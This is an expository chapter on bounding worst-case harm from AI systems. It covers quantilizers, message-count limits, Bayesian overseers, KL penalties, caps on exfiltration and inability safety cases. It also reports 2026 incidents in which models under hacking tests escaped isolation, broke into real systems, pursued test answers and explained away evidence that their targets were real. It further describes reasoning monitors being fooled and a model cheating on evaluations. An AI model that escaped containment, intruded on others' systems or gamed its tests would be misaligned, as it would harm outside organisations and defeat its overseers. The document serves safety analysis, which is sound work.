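A system's *present capabilities* are everything it can do with the tools, permissions and accounts it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* also include everything it could do after using its present capabilities to gain more access, for example by finding a password, earning money or persuading someone to grant permission.

An operator can build a list of reachable capabilities in rounds. Suppose an agent can read a folder, and one file in it contains the password to a database. The operator adds the database to the list. If the database contains a key to the company's payment system, the operator adds the payment system in the next round, and continues until a round adds nothing new. A worst-case bound has to cover everything on the final list.

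This procedure works only if the operator knows every way to get from one kind of access to another. Some of these ways depend on undiscovered software flaws. Others depend on the model's skill, so a better model can have more of them with the same tools. A ceiling based on general tools therefore requires an upper limit on the model's ability, and training compute, prediction loss and training data don't provide one.

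The number of rounds can be large. Mythos 5 needed an account before it could publish its package, and it lacked other things it needed to open the account. It looked for each in turn, tried and failed to get money, and then went back and found a different route. Anyone who considered only what the model could do in one step would have missed this result.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests of hacking skill. In a typical test, the model has to break into a mock target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their models' full capabilities, so they relied on the test environment to contain the models.

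| Company | What the company assumed | What was true | How long detection took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access, and their instructions said so. | A misconfiguration had left the connection open. | Three incidents, the earliest in April, came to light on July 24. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. |
| Google | The model could not get online. | The connection was open, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. | The incidents happened in May. The testing firm notified the affected AI companies in late July. |
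| Meta | The model had no internet access. | A misconfiguration had left the connection open. | Meta announced the incident on August 6 without a date for the intrusion. |
| OpenAI | The models could use the network only to install packages. | The package service had unknown flaws that let the models reach the internet. | The first unintended access was on May 26. A security alert led to an investigation on July 19. |

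The tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta had the same fault because all three companies used the security firm Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.

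OpenAI's case was different because nobody had left a connection open by mistake. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", and the models got out through flaws unknown to OpenAI and the software's maker. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. They also used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

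Detection was slow even though someone had seen part of the problem. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not understand its significance. Agents were back online the day staff finished rebuilding the service. The alert came 54 days after the first access and eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself.

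Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three. The two affected organizations that it managed to reach had not noticed them. The review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Slow detection matters even for a system with a firm spending cap. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the refund agent could pay out up to $275,000 in 54 days, because that period can overlap 55 calendar days. Nobody has a comparable daily figure for a model with an open internet connection, so its potential losses can't be calculated the same way.

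### Whether the models would have stopped

The companies gave different explanations for their models' behavior. Google said that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Its model had mistaken the real systems for part of the test and stopped when it learned they were real.

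Anthropic's first report gave a similar explanation, which the company largely withdrew in September. The explanation had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, and further work showed that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its test and made the evidence clearer, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. An unreleased model had stopped on its own during the original test, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

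Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30 percent. This is a large improvement, though the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation. Neither rate can lower a worst-case bound, because a model that usually stops will sometimes continue.

### What the companies changed

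Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Hacking tests now have no internet access by default, and Anthropic requires testers to verify the isolation before each test rather than assume it. Testers must also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

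Other changes add barriers. A monitoring program can block an action before it runs, end the test and alert a person. Instructions must state which systems the model may access, and they must tell it not to use the internet, rather than saying that none is available. Anthropic had also been applying least privilege to its own systems since the spring. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model parameters or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

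OpenAI is separating its test environments more strictly, so that breaking into one service does not by itself give a model access to the internet. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

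That kind of monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was not real. The monitors that block actions in real time caught the behavior reliably.

Google said its testing partner had changed its procedures, and Irregular said it had fixed all known problems. Meta promised a report once its investigation was complete.

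AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. It contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a fast response can limit only the harm that comes after discovery, and by then the agents had already carried out what AISI called sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations.

### Narrow and general tools on the five tests

| Test | Robot arm | Refund tool with a cap | Browser or code interpreter |
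|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass. Engineers can measure the mass and the top speed. | Pass. The shop sets the cap. | Fail. The operator knows the tool but not everything it can affect. |
| Completely counted | Pass if the count includes the load, and if the arm can set off nothing nearby. | Pass for money, if every kind of payment counts. Fail for leaked data and false statements. | Fail. Tools combine, and the harm can come from other people's systems. |
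| Unable to grow unseen | Pass only if weak motors or a separate circuit limit the speed. | Pass only if the agent cannot change the cap or gain access to another account. | Fail. The system can use its access to gain more. |
| Known conversion factor | Pass for blunt contact with a known part of the body. | Pass. A dollar paid out is a dollar lost, plus any fees. | Fail. One message or command can do any amount of harm. |
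| Low enough to be useful | Pass. The limit can be below the level that causes pain. | Pass. The shop can choose a loss that it can afford. | Neither pass nor fail, since there is no ceiling to judge. |

An operator can sometimes replace a general tool with narrow ones. For example, one tool might only fetch exchange rates, and another might only buy train tickets from one seller, up to a fixed price. Each narrow tool takes work to build and makes the agent less able to handle situations its designers did not foresee. That may be a small loss for a shop that only wants to automate refunds. But a company that wants an agent to do an office employee's varied work will probably give it a browser, and the list of tools then no longer provides an upper bound.

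## Bounds that can be proved, and what they assume

An agent with a browser can take more actions than anyone can list, but its operator can still limit how freely it chooses among them. Under several theorems, such a limit also bounds the chance of harm or the agent's control over its surroundings, however capable the agent is. Each theorem also requires something supplied from outside, such as a source of behavior that people already know to be safe.

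### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

An ordinary optimizer picks whichever action scores highest on its goal, which is dangerous when the goal leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it crashes the market. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a more cautious design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper.

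A quantilizer starts from a *baseline*, a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, so *q* = 0.01 means the top 1 percent.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the baseline, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction *q* means discarding the other actions and scaling up the rest by 1/*q*. For every action, therefore,

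*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

If *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. If a human trade has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per trade. The chance is that high only if every dangerous trade is in the top 1 percent. The limit holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous, and however badly the goal is written. MIRI adds that the limit can cover indirect harm too. A quantilizer will rarely build a second system that maximizes the goal without restraint if people in the baseline rarely do.

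Taylor proved that if all anyone knows about the harm is that the baseline does little of it, no other method can score higher than this one and give the same guarantee. Any method that picks some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the baseline does would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. A commenter in *Explained simply* considers this proof more important than the method itself.

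The theorem limits an average, so a quantilizer can still pick the worst action in the baseline. The one-in-a-million figure also needs evidence. Someone who has watched three million independent trades without a crash can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. But if all those trades took place in calm markets, they provide little evidence about the crash rate in a panic.

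Repeated choices can also weaken the bound. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes ten trades and their harms add up, the total is still at most 100 times the baseline's. But some harms need a particular combination of trades, each harmless alone. The factors of 100 then multiply, and the combined factor can reach 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A designer can avoid this by ranking whole ten-trade plans and applying *q* once, but the baseline then has to be a distribution over whole plans.

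The bound also depends on harm never being negative. Suppose half of the baseline's actions do unmeasured harm worth $1,000 and the other half do unmeasured good worth $1,000. The average harm is zero, but a quantilizer might select only the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizers have no guarantee if the unmeasured part of the goal can be arbitrarily good or bad.

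Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately faulty scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty score in all three, and quantilizers based on human play did better at the real objective. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving game and in pinball. Pinball was the only game that met the theorem's conditions. Even there, the software had to learn the baseline from 380 recorded games, whereas the theorem assumes that the quantilizer can sample from it exactly.

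### Counting the possible messages

An operator can get the same kind of limit by restricting how many different messages a system can send. A message of *k* bits is one of 2^*k* possibilities. Let *h*(*m*) be the chance of harm if people receive message *m*. Even if the system always sends the most dangerous message,

max *h*(*m*) ≤ Σ *h*(*m*) = 2^*k* × (average of *h*(*m*))

The average is the chance of harm from a message picked at random, so the system's choice of message can multiply that chance by at most 2^*k*. This is the quantilizer's inequality again, with random messages as the baseline and *q* = 1/2^*k*. The bound holds because the baseline gives each message a probability of 1/2^*k*, and no system can send a message with a probability above 1.

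For example, a chemist might ask a system which of eight compounds to test next. The answer carries three bits. If testing one of the eight at random has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, testing the one the system picks has at most an eight-in-a-million chance, even if the system is trying to cause an accident.

A simple substitute for a quantilizer, also described in *Explained simply*, connects the two methods. It draws *N* actions from the baseline and takes the best. The chance that a given action is among the draws is at most *N* × *D*(*a*), so the factor is *N*. This is the same *n* × *p* limit that applied to repeated attempts in the discussion of inference budgets. If there are 2^*k* draws, it takes *k* bits to specify which one is chosen.

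Bounds based on limiting output quickly become useless as messages get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token answers. If a random answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, multiplying that chance by ten billion gives a bound of 10,000 on a probability that can't exceed 1. Random text is mostly gibberish and probably much safer than that, but the bound is still at least 1 if even one of the 2^*k* possible messages is sure to cause harm, because the average chance of harm is then at least 1/2^*k*.

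A model that can only approve or refuse a payment outputs one bit. It has two possible messages, so its choice is at most twice as risky as a coin flip. But a coin flip would approve half of all fraudulent payments, so this bound still allows the model to approve all of them.

An operator also has to count everything about the message that can vary. If a system can reply at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, its timing adds ten bits and multiplies the limit by 1,024. Fixing the reply time removes those ten bits. Bits also add up across successive answers, so 100 yes-or-no answers carry 100 bits.

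### What feedback can add to control

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd found a limit that depends on the information entering a system, whereas output limits concern the information leaving it. They compared open-loop controllers, which act without taking measurements, with closed-loop controllers, which measure something first. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the difference with earplugs, which block noise without any information about it, and noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the sound and produce the opposite wave.

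The limit concerns entropy, the standard measure of disorder or uncertainty. If a system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed that

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open, max) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

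The left side is the amount by which a closed-loop controller reduces the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same actions. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's choice of action, which measures how much information about the state the controller obtained and used.

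Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without measuring the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about its state. If a perfect sensor measures the switch first and the controller flips it only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the switch ends up on 10 percent of the time. The sensor then supplies 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits.

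A later proof by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is short:

1. Consider only the cases in which the controller chose a particular action. Within those cases it does exactly what an open-loop controller would do, but it starts from the entropy that remains after looking.
2. The action therefore removes at most Δ*H*(open, max) from that remaining entropy. Averaged over all actions, *H*(*X*′|*C*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*C*) − Δ*H*(open, max), where *X*′ is the final state.
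3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain, so *H*(*X*′) ≥ *H*(*X*′|*C*).
4. Subtracting both sides from *H*(*X*) gives the result, because *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) is *I*(*X*; *C*).

A controller with little information can still have a large effect, because the open-loop term is a maximum over every possible starting distribution and can be very large. Suppose a disk holds a million random bits, and a command wipes it if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A controller that guesses the password removes about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that knows it removes a million bits with only 50 bits of information. The theorem allows this because a controller that always sent one fixed password would also remove a million bits if that password happened to be right. The ceiling is therefore a million bits without any information and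 1,000,050 with the password. The login details that Claude Mythos 5 took from a security company's scanner were also a small amount of information that gave access to much more.

Entropy is a poor measure of harm. Wiping a disk lowers its entropy and scrambling it raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged, but the owner loses the data either way. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, but someone would still have to find one that measures the harm in question. The theorem is more useful for inferring how much information a system has gathered. If the system reduces entropy by more than any open-loop controller could, it must have gathered at least as much information about its surroundings as the excess reduction.

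### An overseer with many theories

A quantilizer needs a safe baseline, but an overseer could instead check each action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how an overseer could limit the risk without knowing how the world works. They compare the overseer to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee acts on the highest estimate of the risk from any member, that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

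The overseer starts with a list of theories and gives each one a *prior weight*, its probability before any data arrive. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favors theories that predict the data well. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The overseer blocks an action if the chance of harm under any of the theories it kept is above a threshold.

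Let *w* be the prior weight of the true theory, and *δ* the chance of failure that the operator will accept. If *α* < *δw*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory in the set

for every action at every time. The proof uses a fact about gambling. In a fair game, a player has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. If the true theory generates the data, then 1 divided by that theory's weight behaves like the player's money in a fair or losing game. The weight therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. More generally, it stays at or above *δw* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Since all the weights add up to 1, a theory with a weight above *α* is always in the set. The highest estimate in a set that contains the true theory can't be lower than the true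 theory's own estimate.

Greater confidence in the bound requires a more cautious overseer. Bengio and colleagues tested the overseer in a game in which an agent pulls one of ten levers for a reward, and a machine explodes if the reward is too high. The machine had 1,024 equally likely settings, so 99 percent confidence requires an *α* of less than about 0.00001. The overseer blocked almost every action when *α* was close to zero. Explosions were frequent when *α* was close to 1, and the overseer then usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing one.

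Small risks also add up, even for an overseer that knows the truth. If it allows a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns, the chance of an explosion can reach 93 percent.

The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the result, argues that nobody can check this independently. For a system that acts in the open world, showing that one of its theories correctly describes everything relevant to harm is much the same problem as showing that the system is safe. The note also points out that the proofs cover only lists whose theories can be numbered one by one, which excludes theories with continuously adjustable parameters.

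Bengio and colleagues state these conditions openly. They add that with independent data from an unchanging source, an overseer without the true theory will settle on the theories closest to it. This provides little assurance, because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The criticism is convincing for an agent on the internet, but less so for a closed environment such as the lever game, where the designers wrote the rules and could list every possible setting.

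The record of harm can also mislead the overseer. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the record shows harm. The two make identical predictions until the record is wrong, and after that the data favor the second. If *α* is small enough, both theories remain in the set until the first such error. The overseer could then block an attempt to tamper with the record, as long as tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

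Nobody has a practical way to run this overseer for a complicated world. An approximation would make errors, and an agent might learn to find unsafe actions that the approximation rates as safe.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers already use a looser relative of the quantilizer. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving too far from its pretrained version, which they use as a baseline. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model *π* and a baseline *β*,

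KL(*π*‖*β*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln[*π*(*a*) / *β*(*a*)]

Making an event certain when its baseline probability is *p* requires a divergence of ln(1/*p*). A total budget of 10 is therefore enough to guarantee an event that the baseline produces once in 22,026 tries, and a budget of 20 is enough for one that it produces once in 485 million. No finite budget allows an event that the baseline never produces.

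That last property would be reassuring if the baseline were a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the baseline is only a prediction of people's behavior, and that an agent can be close to the prediction without being close to the people. Suppose a bank clerk would never send a customer's money to a private account. The clerk's records can't rule this out, so a model trained on them gives it a probability of half a percent. The divergence of the clerk from the model is only 0.005, so the model is a good imitation. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the clerk, because it gives some probability to a transfer the clerk would never make.

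Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for an ideal predictor, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe a person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, and if the added instructions take *L* bits, the longer program has at least 1/2^*L* times the weight of the original.

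The predictor must therefore give the switch a probability of at least 1/2^*L*, and an agent can make the switch while diverging from the predictor by at most *L* bits. The instructions have to specify the event, the reward, a target score and a way to search for a plan. If the event is simple, *L* can be small. *L* doesn't depend on how long the agent acts afterward, or on whether the people in the data would ever behave that way. More training data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

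This ideal predictor can't run on any real computer, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher that earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. With a divergence budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 89 percent of comparisons.

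Staying silent is bad teaching, but it is hardly catastrophic. The experiment also didn't test the argument's claim that the most rewarding plans are simple. It does show that a budget that looks strict when averaged over every token can allow a permanent change of behavior at the start. The quantilizer has the same weakness if its baseline is a learned imitation of people, because 1/*q* then multiplies the harm the imitation would do rather than the harm people would do.

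Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic baseline. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the person, as Bengio and colleagues' overseer does, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them allows. If the set contains the true theory, which this method too must assume, an agent close to the baseline is at least as close to the real person. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a baseline efficiently.

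### How long it takes to copy a model

Some AI developers cap the rate at which data can leave the computers that store a model's parameters. If the parameters take up *S* bytes and at most *R* bytes a day can leave, a thief needs at least *S*/*R* days to copy them over the network. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the minimum is 100 days.

This proof also works by counting messages. A thief who had to guess *n* random bits would succeed with probability 1/2^*n*. Whatever decoding method the thief uses, receiving *k* bits can raise that probability by a factor of at most 2^*k*, so the thief needs about *n* bits to be likely to succeed.

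Real parameters aren't random, however, so *S* must be the smallest size to which a thief could compress them and still have a model worth stealing. At half a byte per parameter, the minimum time falls to 50 days. OpenAI's models had unintended internet access for 54 days in 2026 before an alert led to an investigation, so a cap at this level would have been slightly too loose. The minimum time also falls if the thief already has a similar model and needs only the differences.

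The cap has to cover every way data can leave, including backups, removable drives and answers to customers. A popular service may send its customers much more than 10 gigabytes a day, and a thief could hide parameters in those answers. The cap also does little to protect short secrets, because a password or a description of a new training method can leave in well under a second.

### The five tests

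| Test | Choice limited to a factor of 1/*q* or 2^*k* | Information a controller gathers | Bayesian harm bound | Cap on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass for the factor. The baseline's rate of harm has to come from records. | Pass if the sensors have a known capacity. | Fail in the open world, where nobody knows the true theory's prior weight. | Pass. The operator sets the cap and can estimate the compressed size. |
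| Completely counted | Pass only if the count includes timing and repeated choices. | Pass only if it includes what the controller knew at the start. | Fail unless the true theory is on the list. | Pass only if every route out is under the cap. |
| Unable to grow unseen | Pass only if the baseline stays as safe as it was when someone measured it. | Fail if the controller can look again or add sensors. | Fail if the record of harm can go wrong unnoticed. | Pass only if the agent can't change the cap or open another route. |
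| Known conversion factor | Pass, if harm is never negative. | Fail. Bits of entropy don't measure harm. | Pass for the chance of harm. Its size needs a separate limit. | Pass for a full copy of the parameters. Fail for short secrets. |
| Low enough to be useful | Pass for a short list of safe options. Fail for ordinary text. | Neither pass nor fail, since there is no ceiling on harm to judge. | Doubtful. Strict settings blocked almost every action in the lever game. | Pass if the operator would notice the theft before the copy is complete. |

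The proofs are sound, so these limits can fail only where someone has to supply a safe baseline, a complete list of theories or a closed boundary. The chemist's list is the easiest case. A laboratory can examine all eight compounds beforehand and work out the most damage each could do. The highest of those eight figures is a strict ceiling on the damage, whichever compound the system recommends, and it does not depend on probabilities.

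## What to claim when no quantity bounds the system

Few AI systems have a job as narrow as choosing one of eight compounds. Developers of general-purpose models usually argue that their models aren't capable enough to do serious harm, and support this with tests. This argument is part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because a reliable security chief vouches for the arrangements (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if the robber can go anywhere.

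### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, has listed the ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks* that are safe to test, and a system that fails them could not carry out anything on the list.
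3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing throughout the *deployment window*, the period that the safety case covers, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real attackers and with the AI system.

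One example task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The task stands in for surviving and making money on the internet without human help. A system that completes it may still be harmless, but its developer then needs a different argument to show that. Claude Mythos 5 did something comparable in 2026 when it obtained the account it needed to publish its harmful package.

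Clymer and colleagues think the argument is practical and can be strong, but they expect it to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list.

### A template for hacking

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them at AISI (then the AI Safety Institute), worked out the argument as it applies to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that claim directly, so they divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support.

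Developers first divide the risk into *risk models*, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers must test at least the easiest risk models, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

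The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. The threshold comes from testing people on the same challenges. Suppose apprentices with internet search solve 40 percent of them and non-experts solve 5 percent. The developer then has to show that a non-expert with the AI system solves fewer than 40 percent. Volunteers in a study may not have a real attacker's motives, so even this measurement is approximate.

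The evidence consists of the scores and reasons to believe them. Evaluators should test the system both as an agent and with a person using it through chat, because an agent may achieve more than its user could through chat. To approximate what the most skilled attackers could do, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work improves the results little. Outsiders should then review the records.

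The template also lists *defeaters*, ways the case could fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the system does badly. A government might fine-tune the system on a secret collection of software flaws that the evaluators don't have. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for this, but the template doesn't give a figure.

Nobody can write a proxy task for an unforeseen kind of attack, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the system offline. These measures are barriers, and Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could happen faster than monitors can respond.

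In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers call a system safe because they tested it at release and found no problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. The criticism is fair, and evidence from earlier in development would strengthen a safety case. But that evidence wouldn't set an upper limit on what a model can do, because developers have no design rules that fix a model's abilities in advance.

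AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, is an example of this difficulty. According to the commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, the model scored 76 percent, 80 percent and 7 out of 8 on three hacking tests. OpenAI's safety committee recommended harder tests but decided the model was still below the company's "High" level. The commentary argues that either the scores should have triggered the next level of concern or the tests were too easy.

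OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three models in a new family as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. The company can no longer argue that these models are safe in those areas because they lack dangerous abilities, so it has to rely on safeguards. It still rates all three below High for AI self-improvement.

### Test scores compared with an inventory

A worst-case calculation for an energy-release hazard starts from the total energy stored. A capability test measures only what an AI system did under the conditions of that test. The result is a lower bound on the system's capability, and a test with a more effective elicitation method might reveal far more.

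Success in a test therefore proves that the model has an ability, at least under those conditions, but failure shows only that one combination of prompt, tools, fine-tuning and token budget didn't elicit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when an academic paper makes a claim about a model's abilities without describing how they were elicited, the claim is really about a testing configuration.

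Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in one benchmark. A project called Naptime then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. An evaluator who had applied a tenfold safety margin to the original score would have set the limit at 50 percent, which is still too low.

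Evaluators sometimes can't settle how to score what a model did. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a success rate of 50 percent where AISI used 80. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if they are left out. METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

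### How much later work adds

People keep finding ways to get more from a model after its developer has finished training it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the model's training compute, and *C*′ is the training compute a model would need to do as well without the improvement. If a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP does as well with a search engine as a model trained on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does without one, the gain is 5.

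| Improvement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that tries, remembers and corrects mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
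| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The review took these figures from other researchers' published results, often on the benchmarks where a technique worked best. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so an evaluator shouldn't add those gains again.

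METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5 percent, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to dramatically improve a model that is already competently fine-tuned for this kind of work.

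Naptime and METR got very different but compatible results, because METR averaged over many kinds of task, while Naptime used tools built for one. Attackers usually need only one skill, so the average is a poor guide to the margin a safety case needs.

### Setting a margin

METR advises evaluators to estimate the score a model could reach with plausible later improvements, rather than its current score. A developer can also set the alarm threshold below the level it considers dangerous, leaving a gap that many call a safety buffer. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this buffer with easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that fails even the easier versions is further from being able to do the dangerous task than one that passes them.

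Developers don't always explain how they choose the size of the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25 percent for explaining how its assessments account for later improvements, and asked which improvements and forecasts the company had used.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can state a margin openly. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then extrapolated past growth, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model some time before release, and took the 97.5th percentile. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay under 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophes it was assessing.

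METR limited the conclusion to six months and said that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could invalidate it. It also listed the assurances from OpenAI that it had relied on but not checked, such as that the company had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026 METR measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models. But METR's central estimate for a competitor's model was almost as high as the forecast's worst case, and the upper confidence limit was far above it.

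### Can tests set an upper limit?

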